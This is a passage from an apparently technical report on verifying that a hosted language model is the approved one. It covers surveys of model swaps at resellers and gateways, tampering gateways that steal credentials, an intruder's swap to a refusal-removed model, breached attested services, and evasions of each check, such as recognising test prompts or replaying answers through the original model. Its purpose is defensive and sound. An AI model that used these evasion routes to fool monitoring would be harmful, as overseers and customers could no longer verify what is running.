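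Private tasks, varied wording and realistic test requests only make evasion harder, by forcing the provider to serve the genuine model more often or get better at recognising tests. If the provider answered every test request with the genuine model, its answers would match an honest provider's, and no statistical method could tell the two apart. Cai and colleagues therefore look to hardware attestation, which needs the provider's cooperation. Output tests remain useful for catching careless updates and misrouted traffic, where nobody is trying to recognise the tests.

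## Surveys of live model endpoints

Unlike in a laboratory, only the provider of a commercial endpoint knows what changed, so an unknown share of the failed tests counted in a survey of live services have causes other than a model swap. Field tests are also fairly rare. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluate defences on production services less than half as often as they evaluate attacks.

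### Which endpoints the researchers tested

The surveys cover very different parts of the market. Gao and colleagues tested four Llama models at nine hosts, including Amazon and Microsoft. Chauvin and colleagues could monitor only endpoints that return log probabilities. Bruckner chose 165 of the 342 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, excluding specialised models, among others. Zhang and colleagues requested one open-weight model from several OpenRouter hosts for their live audit with IRIS, the random-string test.

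Two surveys cover gateways. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured ten commercial gateways, which they do not name. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 gateways on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify storefronts and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer doesn't sell them. They searched the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences for unofficial endpoint addresses. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the process until they found nothing new. They found 17 services in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They tested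 only three of the services, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models.

| Survey | Period | Sample | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 31 endpoints at 9 hosts | Meta's published weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Over four months in 2025 | 189 endpoints at 10 providers | Each endpoint's own past |
| Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | September to December 2025 | 24 endpoints at 3 resellers | The developers' own endpoints |
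| Lin and colleagues | Published 2026 | 10 gateways | The developers' own endpoints |
| Liu and colleagues | Published April 2026 | 428 gateways | No reference model; a search for tampering |
| Bruckner | July 2026 | 34 pairs of hosts, each serving the same model | The other host |
| Zhang and colleagues (IRIS) | Published 2026 | 15 pairs of hosts, one model | The other host |

### Hosts of the same open model

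In the 2024 audit, 11 of the 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's weights, some by more than a completely different model would have. If all 31 had matched, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged one or two, so most of the differences were real. But the audit covered the models and serving software of mid-2024, so it is weak evidence about the same hosts today.

The live IRIS audit compared six hosts and distinguished 14 of the 15 possible pairs. If only one host had differed from the others, the audit would have distinguished only five pairs, so nearly every host must have behaved differently from the rest. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to quantisation and to different kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. Comparing hosts with each other can't show which of them, if any, matches the published weights.

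Bruckner found more agreement. The median distance between two hosts' answers for the same model was 0.227, compared with 0.140 for two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 for different models. Ten of the 34 same-model pairs exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models, a cut-off well below the usual distance between unrelated models. The largest distance was 0.716, between Llama 3.2 3B at Cloudflare and at Parasail. Even GPT-4 differed by 0.392 between OpenAI's own service and Microsoft's Azure, a publicly documented sales channel. Bruckner does not allege fraud and notes that updated weights, permitted quantisation or caching could explain such differences.

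One anomaly concerned a model's origin. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own proprietary model, but the model's answers were only 0.141 from those of an open-weight Qwen model, about the distance between two samples of the same model. A customer who approved Palmyra X5 after testing it may have received the same model ever since, but the finding would still matter if the customer's rules restrict where a model may come from.

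### Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues sent their one-letter prompt to each endpoint every hour and collected more than 1.7 million responses. They couldn't use an ordinary 5% test, which would have produced 189 × 24 × 0.05 ≈ 227 false alarms a day. Their alarm rule is much stricter:

1. Each hour, compute the statistic *S* (the average change in the tokens' mean log probabilities) between two adjacent windows of 24 hourly responses.
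2. Compute the running mean μ and standard deviation σ of *S* over 100 such values.
3. Report a change only if *S* ≥ μ + 12σ and *S* > 1.0.

The first condition prevents constant alarms on endpoints with naturally noisy log probabilities, and the second filters out small shifts. On a steady endpoint with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.02, the first threshold is 0.34, so *S* has to reach the floor of 1.0 to raise an alarm. On a noisy endpoint with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, *S* has to reach 1.7.

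The floor is high, since a change of 1.0 in a log probability multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7. In the worked example of log-probability tracking, the permutation test raised an alarm when *S* was only 0.077. The field rule therefore misses many of the small changes that the same statistic can detect in the laboratory.

It can also miss short swaps. If a swap lasts *h* hours, with *h* below 24, and shifts the log probabilities by Δ on average, *S* reaches only about

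(*h*/24) × Δ

A three-hour swap would need a Δ above 8 to exceed the floor. The 53-hour swap at Prime Intellect lasted long enough to fill a whole window, but nobody has reported how much removing a model's refusals changes the first token after the letter "x".

Monitoring detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Observation time, summed across endpoints, was 42.8 endpoint-years, so the rate was about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint-year.

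| Provider, longest observed first | Endpoint-years | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Rate per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 13.0 | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Nebius | 8.2 | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Fireworks | 4.1 | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 3.2 | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| xAI | 2.8 | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Azure | 1.6 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1.1 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
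| DeepSeek | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three zeros aren't equally informative. At the overall rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had 6.9 × 0.86 ≈ 5.9 changes. If changes occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−5.9), or about 0.3%, so OpenAI's endpoints were almost certainly more stable than average under this rule. DeepSeek's single endpoint was observed for about five weeks, which is too short to show whether it was also more stable.

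Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable because the weights are public. Part of the imbalance arises because most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models. If every endpoint at OpenAI, xAI and Azure served a closed model and all the others served open ones, open models changed about 1.1 times per endpoint per year (34/31.5) and closed models about 0.27 times (3/11.3). This fourfold difference may reflect the companies that host open models more than the models themselves.

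At least one alarm, on a model hosted by Chutes, probably came from a superficial change to the tokenizer, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Two other changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so they were probably not measurement noise.

The researchers asked xAI, Fireworks, Lambda and Nebius about suspected changes. None of them explained the changes, though Nebius said that it makes changes regularly. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests of those models impossible through OpenRouter. OpenAI did not add this requirement to its own interface.

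### Unofficial resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested eight models at each of the three resellers. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends an endpoint a set of questions and finds the model in its library whose answers are closest to the endpoint's. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%), the closest model was not the one the reseller claimed to serve. At another three (12.5%), the closest model was the one claimed, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official endpoint. One reseller had five mismatches out of eight, another had four and the third had two.

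In a controlled trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. Random error can't explain the 11 mismatches, but the closest match isn't always the model that was running. Two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, yet their accuracy on competition mathematics problems was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5's. A model that small could hardly have come so close, and the match was poor, so the resellers were probably running something that wasn't in LLMmap's library.

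Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer relative of the claimed model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller wouldn't normally save money that way, although one reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash while its answers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. The clearest signs of a cheaper substitute were at endpoints where the fingerprint and the accuracy both suggested one. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini matched a small Qwen model and did much worse at mathematics. At two resellers, the answers from DeepSeek's reasoning model matched the non-reasoning version.

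A matching fingerprint didn't guarantee the same quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, so an insurer that checked only the model's identity would have accepted them all. But the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.8% on Google's endpoint to about 37% at each reseller. The researchers suspect that the resellers turned off or sharply reduced the model's reasoning to save money, though shortened inputs or wrong settings could have had a similar effect.

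Price did not significantly predict accuracy in a regression on the 24 endpoints (p = 0.49). The sample is too small to rule out a relationship, but customers can't assume that a more expensive endpoint will be more faithful.

### Commercial gateways

Lin and colleagues collected each model's answers from the developer's own endpoint and trained a classifier for that model on features such as correctness, the number of reasoning steps and formatting. For each model, they then sent 55 questions to each gateway five times and counted how many of the 275 answers the classifier classified as that model's.

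| Claimed model | Official endpoint | Gateways tested | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 10 | 47% | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 9 | 13% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 6 | 55% | 87% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 6 | 58% | 77% | 97% |

A gateway that scored 13% for GPT-5 was almost certainly not serving the same thing as OpenAI. Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. One gateway's score of 48% for GPT-5 could mean that it sent about half the requests to another model, or that it sent every request to GPT-5 with a hidden prompt or a different setting that made many answers atypical. The researchers validated the classifiers only on official endpoints, so nobody knows what an honest gateway would score.

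They also tested memory in 25-turn conversations. They gave the model an identity and a user's preference, changed the preference midway and asked about both at the end. GPT-4o on the official endpoint answered both questions correctly in all five runs. The model on one gateway gave one of the two facts correctly in one run and the other in two. The gateway may have switched models or dropped the early part of the conversation to save tokens. If an insurer's gateway dropped early text, the approved model could draft a letter without receiving the start of the claim file.

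Eight of the ten gateways charged what their published prices implied for GPT-4o, while the other two charged 7.6% and 62.8% too much. But this comparison relied on the gateways' own token counts. One gateway whose charges matched its prices reported 365,097 output tokens, compared with 201,060 on the official endpoint for the same questions. It may have served a wordier model or overcounted tokens, and the price check can't detect either.

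Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid and 400 free gateways for tampering. A gateway can read every request and response in plain text, and no provider signs its answers so that customers can detect changes. One paid gateway and eight free ones injected malicious code into the traffic. Across the whole sample, 17 gateways used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. Two gateways attacked only under certain conditions, so a short test could easily have missed others like them. None of these attacks requires a model swap, so all these gateways could have passed every test of model identity while stealing a customer's keys.

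### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The 2024 survey, which flagged 11 endpoints, covered established companies hosting open models, while the 11 reseller mismatches came from three popular resellers of mostly closed models. The combined rate of 22 out of 55, or 40%, therefore doesn't describe any real market. The researchers who tested the resellers don't extend their results even to the other 14 services they identified.

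The rates also measure different things. The 0.86 from hourly monitoring is a number of changes per year, while the 45.8% is a share of endpoints at one time. A reseller that has served the wrong model since its first day would count towards the second figure but not the first. An endpoint that the provider updates every month could raise the first figure without counting towards the second.

Without ground truth, the share of real swaps depends heavily on an error rate that nobody has measured in the field. If a test flags a share *r* of endpoints, has a false-alarm rate *a* and detects a share *d* of swaps, the true share is

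(*r* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

Correcting for LLMmap's laboratory error rates hardly changes the resellers' figure, giving (0.458 − 0.03) / (0.95 − 0.03) ≈ 0.47. But hidden prompts and unusual settings can make endpoints that serve the advertised model fail the test. If they raised the false-alarm rate to 30%, the estimated share of real swaps would fall to (0.458 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) ≈ 0.24.

Even a perfectly reliable alarm wouldn't show whether a boundary violation had occurred, because it doesn't distinguish a new kernel from new weights. The baseline for the insurer's claims assistant specifies the model version and precision but not the kernel, so of the two, only new weights would be a violation.

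### What a customer can infer

Large unannounced changes appear to be uncommon on official endpoints with a fixed model version, at least at OpenAI. None was detected in 6.9 endpoint-years, so the true rate is below 3/6.9 ≈ 0.43 per endpoint per year, with about 95% confidence. This estimate covers only changes large enough to trigger the field rule, and the sample included no endpoints from Anthropic or Google. An alarm on one of these endpoints is unusual enough to justify asking the provider about it.

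A customer using a third-party host of an open model should expect the answers to differ somewhat from those of the published weights and of other hosts, usually without any sign of fraud. The customer should run its acceptance tests on the host it will use and make any gateway send all requests there. If the gateway can choose among six hosts, the customer has in effect approved up to six configurations, though it may have tested only one.

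When a customer buys from an unofficial reseller, the model's name is weak evidence of what is running. A passed test is only somewhat stronger evidence, because the reseller can change its supplier the next day. The operators of 15 of the 17 services disclosed no verifiable identity, and four of the 17 have since closed, so a customer may have nobody to complain to. Privacy alone would rule out such a service for the claims assistant, because its unidentified operator could read every claim file in the prompts.

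## Verifying the running model with hashes, attestation and recomputation

Tests of an endpoint's answers fail if the host recognises them as tests. The host can check much more, because it holds the weight files, starts the serving software and controls the network. If the host cooperates, a customer can also get evidence that doesn't depend on how the answers look. The checks differ mainly in whom the customer still has to trust.

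### Signed weights and the hash at loading

A large model comes as dozens of weight files. The publisher can list each file's hash in a manifest and sign it with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can confirm who issued the list. Before loading the model, the host recomputes the hashes and stops if any differ from the manifest. At two gigabytes a second, checking a 300-gigabyte model takes two and a half minutes, which is short enough to repeat at every start.

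A valid signature shows who published the weights, but not whether the customer approved them. According to vLLM's guide to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the October 2026 files have the same architecture, configuration file, tokenizer and prompt encoding as the September ones, and only the weights differ. If DeepSeek signed both sets, both would have valid signatures and match a baseline that listed only the publisher and settings. The baseline therefore also needs the hash of the approved version.

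A hash check requires trusting the program that computes the hash and everyone who can alter that program. It proves nothing about what happens after the model is loaded.

### From the file on disk to the answer

A server can run the wrong model even when the files on disk are correct. For two of its three test models, *DiFR* created the 4-bit version by setting one option when starting vLLM, a common serving program. This leaves the files unchanged, so their hashes would still match.

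A server can also accept new weights while it is running. SGLang, another serving program, has a network route for weight updates that should require an administrator's password. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that NEAR AI, a company that hosts open models, never set this password. Finally, the endpoint's name may lead to a different machine, leaving the approved model correctly loaded but unused.

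Three ordinary controls narrow this gap:

- **Deployment rules.** The software that manages the cluster refuses to start a server unless its program image, start-up options and weight hash are on the approved list. This prevents the 4-bit option but has no effect on a server that is already running.
- **Continuous configuration checks.** A program on each machine reads the options and loaded weights of the running server every few minutes, and a separate machine compares them with the baseline.
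- **Routing records.** The gateway logs which deployment answered each request. If it passed on 100,000 requests in an hour and the approved deployments counted only 75,000, something else answered the other 25,000.

The routing comparison uses only counts, so it also works at a host that stores no prompts. It might have helped at Prime Intellect, whose investigators recovered several versions of a proxy (a program that forwards traffic) from the intruder's software. If that proxy forwarded traffic to a machine outside the approved set, the counts would not have matched.

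All three controls depend on the host's administrators. An intruder with administrative access can add a hash to the list, stop the checking program or write false records. Keeping the list and the comparison under a separate account makes this harder, but an outside customer must still trust the host to report the result truthfully.

### Remote attestation step by step

Remote attestation replaces the host's word with a statement signed by the hardware. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area in which a program runs in encrypted memory that the host's operating system can't read. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine in this way, and Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a matching confidential mode. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe the procedure for Intel processors and Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. With the customer's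 session added, it runs as follows:

1. **Measured launch.** As the virtual machine boots, the hardware hashes its firmware, and each stage then measures the next, up to the operating system's kernel.
2. **Processor report.** The customer sends a nonce, a random number for one use. The processor's protected software puts the measurements into a report, and a separate component signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to Intel.
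3. **GPU report.** The virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce too. The GPU signs its own measurements with a key that it created at boot, and a permanent key inside the chip certifies the boot key.
4. **Comparison.** A verifier checks both certificate chains and makes sure that Nvidia hasn't revoked any of the GPU's certificates. It fetches Nvidia's expected values for that driver and firmware and compares them with the GPU's measurements. It also compares the virtual machine's measurements with the approved ones.
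5. **Session binding.** The virtual machine creates an encryption key in protected memory and includes the public half in its signed report. The customer encrypts its requests with that key, so only the attested machine can read them.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, says the customer needs to check only that the signature is valid, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is fresh. Without the nonce, a host could present an old attestation report. Miller explains that when software has public source code, anyone can build it and compare the build's fingerprint with the one in the report.

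Without the last step, a host could attest one machine and send the prompts to another. Miller describes a similar flaw at the reseller Venice. The key for encrypting the answers was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrote that field every time. An insider could have inserted another key and read the answers. Unless the protected machine also signed its answers, the insider could presumably have replaced them too. The flaw had gone unnoticed in four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller.

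The launch measurement normally covers code and configuration, but not the hundreds of gigabytes of model weights. For attestation to cover the weights too, the measured program must contain the approved weight hash and load only weights that match it. If the program instead loads whatever model a setting points to, and the host can change that setting without affecting the measurement, the attestation report will pass verification whichever model is running.

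*ENCLAVEX* also checks the running application. A module in the measured kernel hashes it, and an attestation service releases decryption keys only if the hash fits the user's policy. This protects secret weights well, but on its own it wouldn't have stopped the Prime Intellect intruder, because the altered weights were public and needed no key.

The design also addresses administrator access to the protected machine. On clusters managed with Kubernetes, the usual software for running many servers, an administrator can enter a confidential virtual machine with one command and full rights. The launch measurement would not change, because it was taken before the administrator entered. Schambach and colleagues therefore give secrets only to the attested application and disable memory dumps in the kernel.

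Bicakci proposes attesting individual decisions. For each grant application, the system would produce a signed, timestamped record containing the hash of the submission, the measurement of the model and scoring rules, and the output. The insurer could keep the same kind of record for each claims letter. An auditor could later establish which model drafted a letter, though Bicakci stresses that this would not make the letter fair or correct.

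### Two attested services breached in November 2026

Attested services have had serious breaches. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder who had exploited a flaw in SGLang could have observed the requests that one server was processing on 8 November 2026, including those in confidential mode. Miller reports that the intruder reached one of SGLang's control routes through a second flaw, in NEAR AI's proxy. NEAR AI replaced its credentials, fixed the flaw on all servers and acknowledged that confidential computing doesn't protect against vulnerabilities in the software running inside the protected environment.

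The company doesn't report a model swap, but someone who can run code alongside the model can probably also alter it. Attestation would presumably still have succeeded, because the vulnerable software was the approved software.

Phala, another host that sells attested inference, was not fully using the protection. Miller says Phala was apparently one of the three hosts that OpenRouter dropped after the planted-secrets study, and reports that the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected machine. A customer's software should refuse to send prompts to a server in bypass mode, but it can only do this if it checks the attestation report itself instead of relying on the features the host advertises.

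Public code let outsiders find part of the problem at NEAR AI. The app maker teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI software image since July. In August it noted that the control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It missed the route that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. Miller knows of only one professional audit in this area, a 2025 review of dstack, a component that both hosts use. The value of an approved measurement depends on how well the software was reviewed, and most of the reviewers here were volunteers.

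### The cost in speed

Published overheads for confidential inference range from almost nothing to more than half. Zhou and colleagues cite an overhead below 7% for most queries on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, approaching zero for larger models and longer texts. Schambach and colleagues measured a far higher overhead on one H200, also a Hopper chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on B200 chips, changing only whether protection is on or off.

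| Hardware and workload | Throughput overhead |
|---|---|
| One H200, 8-billion-parameter model, one request at a time | 62.8% |
| Same, 64 requests at a time | 35.0% |
| One B200, 8-billion-parameter model, standard SGLang | 34% to 39% |
| One B200, 72-billion-parameter model, patched SGLang | under 1% in most load tests |
| Four B200s, 229-billion-parameter model, well configured | about 1.5% |
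| Eight B200s, same model | about 3% |
| Eight B200s, same model, answers of only 256 tokens | 14.4% |

The main cause on a single chip is the encrypted channel through which the processor gives the GPU its instructions. Each instruction took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of 12.25. One vLLM set-up sent about 185 instructions for each step of text generation, which predicts an extra

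185 × 12.25 µs ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

per step. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. If the software records a whole step in advance and submits it as one instruction, most of this cost disappears. In a synthetic test, the overhead fell from 141% to 4%.

SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU computes the next one. In confidential mode, the standard version also loses time because the GPU has to wait for the copy, but a patch restores the overlap. With several GPUs, encrypted traffic between them adds overhead that software can't remove entirely. This overhead is most noticeable with short answers, because processing the prompt requires heavy traffic and a longer answer spreads the delay over more tokens.

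The H200 overhead probably reflects software more than the chip, since it was measured with a small model on one GPU and shrank as the batch grew. A fixed overhead per step would produce this pattern. The additional application check in *ENCLAVEX* added no measurable overhead.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their results are fairly convincing because they used a paired design and reported the bad configurations. They did not measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection holds. A host that runs standard software and loses a third of its throughput has an obvious reason to turn the protection off.

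### Physical attacks and side channels

A server's owner can open it and add hardware. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported an attack that combines control of the server with an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory, to replay old encrypted data. Encryption stops an attacker from reading a value or inventing a new one, but an old encrypted value may still decrypt properly. Three months earlier, Asad and Grunseid had said that confidential computing hardware detects replayed memory.

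Side-channel attacks infer secrets from timing, memory access or similar traces, so Nvidia restricts precise timers and profiling tools in confidential mode. Zhou and colleagues list side channels among the long-known limits of confidential-computing hardware, and Schambach and colleagues exclude them from the attacks their design must withstand. Most side channels threaten the privacy of prompts rather than the verification of the model's identity. A leaked signing key would threaten both, because its holder could sign an attestation report for any software.

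These limits matter most if the customer suspects the host, which has physical access to the hardware and plenty of time. A network intruder can't normally install an interposer, so attestation is more reliable against outsiders than against a dishonest host.

### Replaying a request with Token-DiFR

A customer can also check an answer by recomputing it on a trusted machine. Two machines running the same model can give different answers because they round numbers differently and sample tokens at random. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, removes the sampling difference by using the same random seed on both machines.

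Many serving programs sample a token by adding random noise to the raw score of each candidate and picking the highest total. The seed determines the noise. Here is an invented example at temperature 1, with two candidates:

| Token | Shared noise | Approved model: score | Total | 4-bit copy: score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "paid" | 0.5 | 4.6 | **5.1** | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| "settled" | −0.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 | **5.2** |

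The approved model picks "paid" and the copy picks "settled". The verifier scores the token it received by how far it falls short of the verifier's own choice:

δ = (ℓ_v + *T* × g_v) − (ℓ_c + *T* × g_c) = 5.1 − 4.8 = 0.3

Here ℓ is the raw score on the verifier's machine, g is the noise and *T* is the temperature. The verifier's token is marked *v* and the claimed token *c*. Rounding on an honest machine might shift the scores by a few hundredths, but "paid" would still score highest and δ would still be 0. The verifier caps very large values, averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds what honest machines produce.

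The Token-DiFR experiments covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and used about a million generated tokens per configuration. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between machines running the model as specified. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect lower precision in the model's working memory.

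Detection was worst on the 30-billion-parameter model when the honest reference included different GPU types. In that case, the standard score could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the approved 1.0. One honest implementation also differed from the others about as much as the version with lower-precision memory. The researchers left that implementation out of the main comparison and concluded that users must decide which differences to accept, the same decision they make when writing the baseline.

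Unlike the earlier black-box tests, replay needs no special test requests. The customer can choose an ordinary answer to check after receiving it, so the host can't know in advance which answers it must produce honestly. Checking an answer also takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier processes the whole finished text in one pass, typically at three to five times the throughput of generation.

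Recomputation requires the weights, the sampling code and a seed for each request. Only the provider can recompute a closed model's answers. A customer can start checking an open model without the host's cooperation by sending requests at temperature 0, which need no seed, but a dishonest host could serve the right model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other setting. The verifier also needs the prompt and the answer, so a host that stores no requests must replay them immediately or leave the check to customers who keep logs.

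The customer must trust its own copy of the weights and its own machine. Passing the test shows that the sampled answers fit the approved model, but is weak evidence about the others. The researchers did not test a copy of the model with its refusals removed, or speculative decoding, a common technique that speeds up generation by drafting several tokens at once.

### Committing to internal activations with TOPLOC

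Comparing output tokens does little to detect a swap when the approved model and its replacement choose the same token. TOPLOC instead has the host send a compressed record of the model's activations, the numbers computed inside it. The record contains the 128 largest values in the final hidden layer and their positions. A verifier runs the same text through trusted weights and compares the resulting activations with the record.

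Zhou and colleagues say TOPLOC can detect changes in the model, prompt or precision, but *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantisation. A threshold fitted to each model should help, and *DiFR* used one when comparing TOPLOC with its own variant, Activation-DiFR.

That variant multiplies the activations by a random matrix known to both sides, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving distances. It detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. To detect lower-precision working memory equally well on one model, it needed 0.31 bytes per token, compared with 0.63 for TOPLOC. On the hardest combination of chips, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

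Neither record proves that the model wrote the text. A host can produce an answer by any means, then run it through the approved model and send valid activations. The researchers reply that this removes the incentive to cheat, because the host still has to run the expensive model. That would deter a host that wants to save money, but not an intruder who wants different answers and isn't paying for the computer.

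### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the customer would not need to trust a chip maker or have the weights. The host publishes a commitment, a short value that binds the host to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, the host sends a proof that those weights produced it. The customer still has to confirm, for instance with the developer, that the commitment belongs to the approved model.

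The published costs rule this out for live services. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the system zkLLM took 986 seconds to create the commitment and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass, the computation behind a single token. A 2,000-token answer would require

2,000 × 803 seconds ≈ 18.6 days

of proving, though the host should need to commit to the weights only once. A 2025 system took 2,646 seconds per token on a 7-billion-parameter model. zkLLM is also the only zero-knowledge system among the 50 defences in the November 2026 review by Zhou and colleagues, and Bicakci still judged such proofs prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters in April 2026.

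### The checks against a replaced deployment

At Prime Intellect, an intruder with administrative access replaced one of several deployments with an altered copy and left the tokenizer and settings unchanged. Nobody has reported running these checks against that swap, so the following table is inferred from how each check works.

| Check | Would probably expose the swap if | Would probably miss it if |
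|---|---|---|
| Hash at loading | The copy starts through the host's normal loading program | The intruder starts a different server program |
| Deployment rule | The list ties each hash to one endpoint | The intruder can edit the list |
| Configuration check | It includes the loaded weights | It covers only the tokenizer, chat template and settings |
| Routing record | The copy answers from a new machine | The copy takes over the approved machine |
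| Attestation | The measured program fixes the weight hash, and customers check every session | The host allows a bypass, or the weights lie outside the measurement |
| Token-DiFR | The verifier replays enough answers from the altered deployment | All the replayed answers come from the others |
| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | The copy's own activations go into the record | The intruder runs the answers through the original model first |
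| Zero-knowledge proof | Customers require a proof tied to the approved weights | The host can't afford to produce proofs |

The deployment rule has to tie hashes to endpoints because some hosts serve altered models legitimately. NEAR AI, for example, launched abliterated models for security teams in October 2026. At such a host, the hash of an altered copy could already be approved for a different endpoint.

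How well Token-DiFR detects an altered copy would depend heavily on which requests are replayed. If the original refuses a request and the copy complies, their answers should diverge within the first few words. Nobody has measured how many tokens of ordinary claims letters would be needed to detect the change. The verifier should also score each answer separately, because averaging over all deployments would dilute the evidence from the altered one.

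If the host's own staff could run only one check, they would probably get the most for their effort by comparing the loaded weights' hash from an account that the cluster's administrators can't change. Customers get broader coverage from attestation, which applies to every request they encrypt to the verified machine, than from replay, which checks only a sample.

### Who can put these checks in place

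Customers cannot use most of these checks on their own. Zhou and colleagues identify ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that no customer can adopt alone: confidential-computing GPUs, zkLLM and eight protocols that compute on hidden inputs. Only two of the eight protocols have run on a model with at least 7 billion parameters, and one of those needed about five minutes per token.

Customers can deploy six of the 20 defences against the provider that the review lists. Five of them disguise or withhold sensitive parts of the prompt and do not identify the model. The sixth is model equality testing, which uses only the model's answers. Token-DiFR at temperature 0 partly qualifies as a seventh for customers of open models, although the review did not evaluate it.

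Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act and NIST's risk framework, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request. The insurer would have to negotiate that right in its contract, for example by requiring an attestation report for every session or a seed with every answer. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which may improve the insurer's bargaining position.

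## Detecting added and altered tools

Hashes and attestation can establish which model is running, but even an approved model calls whatever tools the application gives it. Tools are easier to check than models in one respect, because a tool definition is a short text that the customer can read in full, but the definition doesn't determine what the tool does.

### How an application learns of its tools

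In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server offers tools, and the client is the part of the application that talks to the server. The version in force in December 2026 came out on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and the next is due on 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies how clients list and call tools. The client sends a `tools/list` request and the server returns its tool definitions, sometimes over several pages. Each definition has a name, a description and an input schema for the tool's parameters. It can also include annotations, which are the server's own hints about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments.

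To be notified of changes to a server's tool list, a client must open a long-lived stream and request the notices. Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) forbids servers to send any kind of notice that the client hasn't requested. The notice contains no details, so the client must fetch the list again to find out what changed. Servers "should" send these notices but don't have to, and a hostile server can withhold them. Clients can also ignore them. The thread *MCP* on the forum of the code editor Cursor reports that the editor didn't act on notices during a session.

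Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes three other changes in the July version that affect monitoring:

- Each list comes with a period for which the client may reuse it, five minutes in the specification's example. A monitor that reads a stored copy can miss a change for that long.
- Servers no longer resend messages lost when a stream breaks. A client that reconnects should therefore fetch the list at once.
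- The list may no longer differ between connections, although it can still depend on the caller's permissions. A separate monitor must therefore use the application's own credentials.

The last rule restrains only honest servers that follow the new version. According to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026), servers may support both old and new versions, and the specification sets no date for retiring the old ones. The check is therefore safest in a gateway that inspects the same tool list the model is about to receive.

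### Where a change enters without fresh approval

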